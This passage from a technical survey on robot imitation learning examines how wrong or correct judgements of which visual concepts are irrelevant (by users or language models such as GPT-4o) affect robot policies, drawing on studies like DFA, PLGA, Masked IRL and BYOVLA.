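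A network can be highly accurate and still fail to respond to changes that should alter its output. In one simple test, a network classified points as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10 with 100 percent accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classification. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for using features that predict the class but not for using everything that distinguishes the classes. A policy can therefore ignore something its owner cares about even if every answer people gave was correct.

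*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines invariance that designers imposed on purpose, which is closer to DFA's case. To make classifiers of handwritten digits withstand small malicious changes to an image, designers trained them to give the same answer for every change below a certain size. They assumed that no such change could turn one digit into another. This relevance judgement is wrong for large enough changes, since altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

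One of these classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on at least 87 percent of the test images under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within this limit and asked 40 people what they saw.

| Images | Classifier agrees with the original label | Classifier agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by a program | 96% | 63% |
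| 50 made by hand | not reported | 12% |

The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label was still right after every permitted change. A test that makes the same assumption can't reveal that it's wrong. The classifier passed when scored against the original labels, but did no better than chance when scored against people's judgement of the handmade images.

Training against malicious changes had made the problem worse. On the program's images that people now saw as a different digit, an undefended network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while five defended ones agreed between 8 and 27 percent of the time. Classifiers that had also trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which are still the same digits, agreed with people more often. Learning to ignore changes that don't affect the digit thus gave some protection against ignoring changes that do, but those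 classifiers trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

These images were designed to expose the fault, so the percentages don't predict how often a household robot would fail. But an ordinary ceramic mug can cause the same problem in a home, even when no one is trying to trick the robot.

### A partial test in robot policies

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, ran an experiment that resembles wrongly judging a visual concept irrelevant. They replayed demonstrations of seven simulated LIBERO tasks and changed what the robot's two cameras showed while keeping the recorded actions. In some of the training data, the wrist camera showed the target object ten centimetres from its true place. A policy trained on this data learns that moving the object ten centimetres calls for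 no change in the robot's movements, which is false.

Success fell by 5.5 percentage points for Diffusion Policy, an imitation learner that produces actions by gradually removing noise, and by 8.5 points for ACT. When both cameras showed the object shifted in the same direction, Diffusion Policy's success fell by about 4.3 points, although that comparison used an older batch of policies. Shifting the object in different directions in the two views lowered success by a further 3.3 points.

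The losses were small considering how much the policies depended on the object's position. When policies trained without shifts were tested with one through the wrist camera, their success fell by 33 points. The training data also kept each original demonstration alongside four altered copies, which probably limited the damage. DFA keeps the original too, but in VIMA it would be one of 81.

The experiment also measured success on ordinary tasks that involved no user's preference. A wrong relevance judgement does harm when the right action depends on the ignored concept, so a policy could keep a high average score and still bring its owner the wrong mug. A direct test would retrain robot policies on relevance judgements with a known share of errors and measure the damage in scenes where the ignored concept matters. Such a test may not exist yet, and without one, any estimate of how much more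 harmful one kind of error is than another is a guess.

### Correct answers can do harm too

The worked decision assumed that ignoring a truly irrelevant concept does no harm, but *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can be too optimistic. Suppose the right answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and a spurious feature *s* = *z*₁ + 1.5*z*₂ accompanies the two real features. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. As in the cup-and-bowl example, training picks the smallest weights that fit.

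| Model | Rule it learns | Prediction for *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 1 (right answer: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| With the spurious feature | *z*₁ + *s* | 3.5 |
| Without it | 2*z*₁ | 2 |

The training example gives no information about *z*₂, but *s* gives some, and the smaller model loses it. If *s* fell as *z*₂ rose, removing *s* would help instead. Khani and Liang prove that the relation between the spurious feature and the right answer is not enough to predict whether removing the feature will help or hurt, because the effect also depends on the directions in which the training data did not vary.

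The same effect appeared in a small neural network that judged from photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the information about earrings lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5 to 82.5 percent, but accuracy fell from 95.0 to 84.1 percent for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3 to 59.1 percent for people wearing earrings but no lipstick. Removing another spurious feature, hair colour, made the network somewhat more dependent on earrings.

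The network had only 1,000 labelled photographs, and in a related experiment with digits the loss shrank as the training data grew. Few-shot robot training is closer to the small-data case. DFA's repainting differs from deletion because it adds examples and leaves the input unchanged. But a policy that can no longer use the mug's material might rely more on its colour, and the owner would find out only when a mug of a new colour arrived.

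Varying a visual concept too much in training can also harm a policy when the concept was correctly judged irrelevant. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) reports that Diffusion Policy's success rate at putting a mug on a coffee maker fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent when its training images had more varied backgrounds and tabletops. The paper suggests that the variation was too strong for the policy to learn well.

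### When neither yes nor no is right

Some answers are wrong because the question doesn't allow a correct one. Suppose a user of VIMA demonstrates the task with a blue object and would accept any of the 81 colours except red. DFA makes 79 correct copies and one wrong one if the user says colour is irrelevant, and makes no copies if the user says it is relevant.

Letting the user list exceptions, so that red is left out of the copies, may not be enough to fix the error. A policy that has learned to treat 80 colours alike will probably treat red the same way, because no training example shows red being treated differently. The user also has to demonstrate what the robot should do with a red object, and that demonstration needs enough weight in training to affect the policy despite the examples in 80 other colours.

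If the instruction names the concept, the program can change the instruction along with the picture. In *ReShoot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a red cube on a tray. A video model then redrew each demonstration with a blue cube, and a language model changed the instruction to match. If the instruction had stayed the same, the copies would have taught the robot that "red" includes blue. When tested with both cubes on the table and told to take the blue one, the original policy succeeded in 0 of 21 trials and the retrained policy in 9.

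On another robot, the same researchers treated colour as irrelevant. They took 100 demonstrations with black objects and redrew the objects in several other colours, and success with recoloured objects rose from 0 to 19 out of 40 trials. Both experiments used the same kind of image edit, but colour was supposed to decide the action in only one of them, and the researchers knew which one beforehand.

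Retraining may have hurt the first robot's performance. With a lone red cube and the original instruction, its success fell from 14 to 10 out of 20 trials. The drop could be due to chance, but there were too few trials to rule out a real loss.

Relevance can also change during a task. A mug's material may not matter while the robot fetches it, but it matters once the robot has to put the mug in a microwave, because metal must not go in. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) makes the general point that which visual information is relevant depends on the task and its current state. A user will call the mug's material relevant or irrelevant depending on which step they have in mind.

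One could ask about each stage separately and repaint the mug only in the frames where its material doesn't matter. With VIMA's eight object properties, a two-stage task would then need up to 16 answers. Repainting part of a demonstration also makes the mug change material partway through. This would not affect a policy that acts on single images, but one that compares successive images would be trained on a change that never happens in a real kitchen. It might be simpler to cut the demonstration into two tasks, "fetch the mug" and "heat the mug", and ask about each.

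Chavan and colleagues trained a predictor to recognise stages, which avoids the question but requires someone to define the stages in advance. Knowing the stage would also not have been enough in their instrument-handling task.

Two people who share a robot may give different answers and both be right. Pooling their answers would produce a policy that suits neither. The program therefore has to store each answer with the name of the person who gave it, and the robot has to identify whose request it is carrying out. People may also change their minds. If an owner stops caring about material and says so, the program adds the copies it had left out. An owner who starts caring about material is harder to accommodate, because the policy may have lost the ability to distinguish materials and needs new demonstrations in which material decides the action.

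### Catching a wrong answer

Besides the old policy's runs, DFA could show the user how the retrained policy behaves before the robot uses it. For the owner who wants only the glass mug, the most informative scene would have a glass and a ceramic mug side by side. If the robot picked the ceramic one, the owner would see the mistake without having to think about concepts. In the worked example, if the owner also mistakenly rejected one in ten correct changes, this preview would have to catch about 61 percent of the wrong answers for augmenting to be worthwhile.

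Owners won't watch 80 previews, one for each colour, so a program would have to choose a few. Misleading choices or unrealistic generated scenes could give the owner false confidence. People may also focus on the mug and miss other changes in the robot's behaviour, just as participants in ASQ's study became less careful about features the robot had not asked about.

Allowing people to answer "not sure" takes less effort and would let a program distinguish doubts from real preferences. Suppose enough people chose it that the share wrongly saying "irrelevant" fell from 21 to 7 percent, and the share rightly saying it fell from 90 to 80 percent. The remaining "irrelevant" answers would be wrong 8 percent of the time, and the expected loss after one of them would be 0.80 with augmentation and 0.92 without it. These numbers are also invented, and the option does not help when people are confidently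 wrong.

Testing the retrained policy in edited scenes can reveal damage that the user did not foresee. *It's Not Just More Demos* describes an audit that edits a scene without changing the task, measures which edits disturb the policy's actions, and chooses training examples to repair those weaknesses. A policy that has become too invariant would pass this audit, so the test also needs task-relevant changes, such as replacing the mug with a bowl or moving it to the left.

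Running both kinds of test is not enough to show that the relevance judgement itself was wrong, because someone still has to decide what the policy should do in each scene. If the program takes that decision from the owner's earlier answer, it repeats the mistake in the digit classifier's guarantee. The owner needs to decide again for at least some of the scenes.

Errors that get through do less harm if the change can be undone. The program would have to save the old policy, the original demonstration and the owner's answer, and label the copies it made from that answer. It could then retrain from the old policy without those copies, while keeping what the robot had since learned from other demonstrations. In the worked example, if this reduced the loss from wrongly ignoring a concept from ten demonstrations to four, augmenting after a single answer would have a slightly lower expected loss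 than not augmenting (0.76 against 0.81).

An owner can undo a mistake only after noticing it, and a robot smoothly fetching the wrong mug is harder to notice than one crashing. The robot could tell the owner the first time it applies an earlier answer to a new object, for example by saying that it is treating a metal mug like the glass one. The message takes the owner a few seconds and comes while the mug is in view, so the question should be easier to answer than it was after the crash.

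## Can a language model judge relevance in the person's place?

A language model has learned from a great deal of text what people usually care about, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. It can judge every concept in a scene without interrupting the user. One simulated tabletop in this section has 48 types of object and 17 colours and textures, so each task requires 65 judgements. A person would need about eight minutes to make them at 7.2 seconds each, the average for a feature query in Cakmak and Thomaz's study.

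### Guessing the preference behind a change in behaviour

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier method called language-guided abstraction (LGA). In LGA, a program describes the scene in words, a language model picks the features that matter for the instruction, and the policy receives only those features. For "throw away the can", the model would leave out a laptop lying in the robot's path. That is a mistake if the user wants the robot to keep clear of electronics but hasn't said so.

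The newer method, PLGA, looks for signs of such unstated preferences in the demonstrations. It searches for two demonstrations *τ* and *τ*′ with

‖*τ* − *τ*′‖² > *κ*  and  *f*(*s*, *ℓ*) = *f*(*s*′, *ℓ*),

where *s* and *s*′ are the starting scenes, *ℓ* is the instruction and *f* is what LGA keeps of a scene. The user moved differently, but the scenes look the same once LGA has dropped the supposedly irrelevant features. One of the dropped features may therefore have mattered.

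The program then gives GPT-4 the features the two scenes share, the features that differ, and the fact that the user's path changed. GPT-4 returns a list of possible preferences with confidence scores that sum to one. Further queries use the chosen preference to determine which object types and colours the policy should see.

Suppose the owner who thinks of the glass object as a cup gives two demonstrations of "get my mug". In one, the owner fetches a ceramic mug, and in the other, the owner leaves the glass on the shelf. GPT-4 might suggest that this owner avoids fragile things, or transparent ones. The two guesses would lead to different behaviour with an opaque glass mug.

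The robot asks the user when the scores are spread over several guesses. PLGA measures the spread by the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, and the robot asks if *H* is at least 1. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64, so the robot accepts the top guess, while scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, so it asks. An even split between two guesses gives 0.69, so the robot would pick one without asking. With base-2 logarithms, the same split gives exactly 1, and the robot would ask.

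The scores on the list must sum to one, so they also cannot express "none of these". As a result, the guess can be confident but wrong when an owner has an unusual reason.

Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA without questions, on nine simulated scenarios with widely shared preferences, such as not sweeping food across a hot stove. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation learning, but the advantage was significant in only four of the nine.

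They then asked 12 people about more personal preferences, such as a favourite food or a preferred dish. Each participant described their preferences in a sentence and, in a separate condition, corrected a list of relevant features that the model had proposed. Participants found giving the sentence significantly less demanding and less frustrating than correcting the list. Policies trained with these sentences also did better than those trained without asking. LGA, which leaves personal preferences out, did best among the methods that did not ask, so guessing a preference worked no better than ignoring it.

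Peng and colleagues scored the policies by treating the participants' corrected lists as the truth. They cite DFA as part of the evidence that people can select features in this way, but none of the five people in DFA's pilot did better than chance at listing what mattered. Peng and colleagues' participants had a full list of features to work from, which probably helped.

The study also did not use new cases to test the decision to ask. The researchers chose the personal tasks to be ambiguous, confirmed that entropy was higher for them than for the earlier nine, and used those results to set the threshold.

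A final test used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, a person steered it around a drill on the floor but straight over a shirt. The trained robot then avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, neither of which had appeared in the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues report that Spot completed its two tasks consistently, but they give no success rates. They attribute most failures to the program that describes objects in words. It helped here that the language model links drills and laptops as electronic devices. But a user who avoids drills because they are sharp would give the same demonstration, and might not mind the robot stepping over a laptop.

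### Making a reward ignore what the model marks as irrelevant

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge relevance for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The method's input is 19 numbers for positions and rotations, so it has not had to find relevant concepts in camera images. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number *j* as relevant (*m<sub>j</sub>* = 1) or irrelevant (*m<sub>j</sub>* = 0).

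Training adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises any change in the reward *r* when that number is irrelevant:

*L*<sub>mask</sub> = E[Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − *m<sub>j</sub>*) |*r*(*s*<sup>(*j*)</sup> | *ℓ*) − *r*(*s* | *ℓ*)|].

Here *s*<sup>(*j*)</sup> is the state *s* with noise added to its *j*th number. The total loss is *L*<sub>IRL</sub> + *λL*<sub>mask</sub>, where *L*<sub>IRL</sub> measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the state's numbers, an irrelevant number with weight *w* adds |*w*|/2 to the penalty on average.

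In the earlier cup-and-bowl example, such a penalty on the robot's action would determine which of the equally well-fitting weights the robot learns. It learns (1, 0) if the bowl is marked as irrelevant, but if the cup is marked as irrelevant by mistake, it learns (0, 1) and goes to the place beside the bowl.

A demonstration with the cup and bowl apart can correct that mistake. Suppose both objects are at 20 in one scene, and in another the cup is at 10, the bowl is at 40, and the person reaches to 10. With *λ* = 10, the mistaken mask adds 5|*w<sub>c</sub>*| to the squared errors, and the best weights are about 0.99 for the cup and 0.01 for the bowl. If the program had instead deleted the cup's position from the input, no demonstration could have taught the robot to follow the cup.

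Hwang and colleagues found the same difference in simulation. They drew simulated users from 242 possible preferences and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two movements. Deleting the numbers that GPT-4o had marked as irrelevant worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, but the penalty still helped. Masked IRL did up to 15 percent better than a reward model that received the instruction but no mask. That model needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

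The masks were better when the instructions were clear. When an instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested instructions the person might have meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time.

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked (recall) |
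|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept everything that mattered and about one unnecessary number in five. Keeping unnecessary numbers is fairly harmless, because it only leaves the reward free to depend on something irrelevant. Recall fell slightly after clarification, although Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improved every measure. The model still told the robot to ignore nearly 12 percent of the numbers that mattered.

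A test on a real robot arm measured how much worse the movement chosen by the learned reward was than the best one available. This shortfall was 59.4 percent smaller with correct masks than without masks, and 44.8 percent smaller with GPT-4o's masks. Errors in GPT-4o's masks therefore removed about a quarter of the gain from correct masks.

Many of the 242 preferences were unusual, such as keeping the mug close to the laptop. The instructions described these preferences, so GPT-4o did not have to guess them. The clear-instruction results show that a model can identify the relevant features from a stated preference, which is easier than judging what a person has left unsaid.

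### Editing the camera image while the robot works

DFA edits scenes to find the cause of a failure, and a person then judges whether that cause matters to the task. BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA") automates both steps and needs neither a failed run nor retraining. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) give GPT-4o the instruction and the first camera image and ask which objects and backgrounds are irrelevant. Another model then outlines them.

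The program then tests whether each irrelevant region *r* affects the policy. It blurs an object, or adds noise to a background, and compares the planned movements before and after:

Δ(*r*) = (1/*KT*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*a<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup>* − *ã<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup>*‖,

where *T* is the number of planned steps and *K* the number of times the program samples the plan. If the average difference is at least 2 millimetres for an object, or 1 millimetre for a background, the program paints the object out or recolours the background. The policy acts on the edited image.

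BYOVLA therefore edits a region only if it is both irrelevant and influential. Its test for influence is weaker than DFA's test for causation, because a region can shift the arm by 2 millimetres without making the run fail.

Hancock and colleagues tested two VLAs on a real arm in a toy kitchen. One of them, Octo, put a carrot on a plate in 67 percent of runs without distractors, and adding five distractors lowered this rate by about 40 percentage points. BYOVLA restored the original rate. Painting out every irrelevant object did not, probably because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes and an empty counter was unlike them. Using a type of saliency map to choose which regions to alter also failed.

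The other model, OpenVLA, always put an eggplant in a pot when there were no distractors, but its success rate fell by 40 percentage points when they were added. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points, but painting out everything irrelevant recovered as much, so the sensitivity test had no clear benefit here. With 15 runs per condition, 20 points is three runs. GPT-4o often failed to list the lids on the stove, which may explain why performance did not recover fully. The five worked examples given to GPT-4o came from the same kitchen, and the researchers had adjusted the 2-millimetre threshold there, so a new kitchen might need some tuning.

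The query to GPT-4o took under three seconds and cost less than a cent. The remaining steps took about two seconds with Octo, which plans 13 times a second without them. The researchers did these steps only at the start of each run, because nothing else in the kitchen moved.

The BYOVLA experiments used distractors that didn't require the arm to take another path. If an object stood in the arm's way and GPT-4o called it irrelevant because the instruction didn't mention it, BYOVLA could hide the obstacle from the policy. BYOVLA also cannot fix the problem with the glass mug, because it edits whole objects and the mug is relevant.

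Later work has mostly changed how the program chooses what to hide. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) argue that BYOVLA can alter the target if both of its checks go wrong. Their method protects the robot and the objects named in the instruction, and paints out likely clutter without testing whether it affects the policy. In simulation, with 18 similar objects around a spoon, the method raised π<sub>0</sub>'s success rate from 43.0 to 77.5 percent, with 200 runs for each figure.

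The program compares confidence scores to tell the target from lookalikes. If the target is a spoon and the program scores a spatula 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, the difference of −0.3 counts against choosing the spatula. Without this check and a related one, the success rate was 65.0 percent.

In a task with a carrot and a plate, however, the method consistently did worse than leaving the image unedited. Song and colleagues suggest that this happened because moderate clutter resembles the policy's training scenes and editing can distort the image. This fits the result with Octo and is a reason to keep a sensitivity test.

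Objects that the robot should not touch can also help it interpret an instruction. *IA-VLA* (2025) points out that duplicates of the target can be essential for spatial reasoning. If the owner asks for the second mug from the left, painting out the first one changes which mug is second.

Other methods leave the image intact or learn what to keep. *DTP* (2026) removes distracting parts of the image inside the VLA. It reports that, in every model tested, more attention to irrelevant regions was correlated with lower success, though this doesn't establish that the attention caused the failures. *See Less, Specify More* (2026) uses a learned mask. Its robot sorted clothes successfully in all three trials while a person moved unfamiliar objects around it, but three trials are too few to estimate a success rate.

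Evaluations now also separate influence from relevance. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) measures how much blurring each region changes a VLA's actions, and uses a separate mask to identify the irrelevant regions. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) tests whether actions stay the same when an edit preserves the task's meaning and change when it doesn't.

### A preference that is not in the input

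A language model that receives only "get my mug" and the camera image has no basis for giving different answers for the two owners with identical robots. If 90 percent of owners accept a glass mug, the model's most accurate strategy is to answer "irrelevant" every time. It would then be right for 90 percent of owners, compared with the 79 percent accuracy of participants in DFA's study on relevant concepts, but it would be wrong for all of the other 10 percent.

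A more capable model would probably have listed the stove lids that GPT-4o missed, but it still could not identify the unusual owner without more information, such as a demonstration or an earlier answer.

ASQ filters features before looking for neglected ones, and this filter can settle such cases without anyone noticing. Merker and colleagues describe the task to GPT-5.2 and ask, for each feature, whether "a typical human would consider" it necessary. They instruct the model to answer 1 only if ignoring the feature would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and 0 if the effect is unclear. ASQ drops any feature that gets a 0, so the robot never asks about it.

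A filter is useful because it reduces the possible sets of neglected features, for example from 256 with eight features to 16 with four, and spares the user pointless questions. But the prompt has the model label doubtful features "irrelevant", and wrongly excluding a relevant feature is usually the worse mistake. The mistake does less damage than in DFA, since ASQ doesn't train the policy to ignore the feature at this point, but the robot loses its chance to find out that the feature matters.

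Merker and colleagues tested the filter with simulated users who cared about the laptop, the person, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup, but not about an apple, a bowl, a fork or a marker. ASQ matched or outperformed asking about random features. A real person might care about the bowl if it were an heirloom, but no simulated user did, so the experiment covers only people with typical preferences.

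The model's answers can be treated as a prior, the probability assigned to each set of neglected features before seeing the demonstrations. An answer of 0 for the bowl gives every set that includes it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. If the prior probability that the bowl belongs in the set were 5 percent instead, evidence ten times as likely if it belongs as if it doesn't would raise that probability to 34 percent.

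*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a softer rule. It asks a language model about each feature several times, and if most answers are "irrelevant", it sets the strength of a prior in proportion to their share. Six such answers out of ten give the prior 60 percent of its full strength. This helps when the model's answers vary, but agreement among them shows only that the model is consistent. The model may call the heirloom bowl irrelevant ten times out of ten because nothing in the prompt suggests otherwise.

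| Method | What the model receives about this user | What happens in doubtful cases | Effect of a wrong "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLGA | The instruction and two scenes in which the user acted differently | The robot asks if the guesses are spread out | The policy does not see the feature |
| Masked IRL | The instruction and, if it is vague, a demonstration | The model must still choose 0 or 1 | Training discourages the reward from using the feature |
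| BYOVLA | The instruction and the first image | Anything the model does not list stays in the image | The program may hide the object |
| ASQ's filter | A description of the task | The model answers 0 | The robot never asks about the feature |

### When to pass the question on

Whether to ask the user about a concept depends on *p*, the chance that it matters to them. We can extend the earlier illustration, keeping its penalties (10 for wrongly ignoring a concept, 1 for an unnecessary demonstration) and its rates of "irrelevant" answers (21 percent when the concept matters, 90 percent when it doesn't). We set the penalty for a question at 0.3 because a feature query took about 0.3 times as long as a demonstration in Cakmak and Thomaz's study.

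| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept "irrelevant" and augment | 10*p* |
| Keep the concept without asking | 1 − *p* |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 0.3 + 10 × 0.21*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 2*p* |

Asking is best when *p* is between 5 and 20 percent. Below 5 percent, the robot can accept the model's judgement. Above 20 percent, it should treat the concept as relevant, because one answer is too unreliable to justify ignoring it. If people always answered correctly, asking would be best between 3 and 70 percent. These limits depend on invented penalties, but they show that even a model that is usually right should ask about material if one owner in ten cares about it.

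The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. It can be high when the model has information about what most people want but none about this particular user. Designers could estimate *p* by asking many people the same question, then ask the user about the concepts on which those people disagree.

The robot could also ask the person a question when PLGA's test finds an unexplained change in behaviour, even if GPT-4 assigns high confidence to an explanation. For example, if someone says "Stay away" and the demonstration avoids several objects, the robot can ask "Away from what?" instead of choosing for them.

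The language model can still drop concepts that hardly anyone cares about and turn its best guess into a short question, such as "Should I avoid all electronics, or only the drill?" The program can then add the owner's answer to the model's input for later tasks, so that the next judgement draws on what this owner has said.
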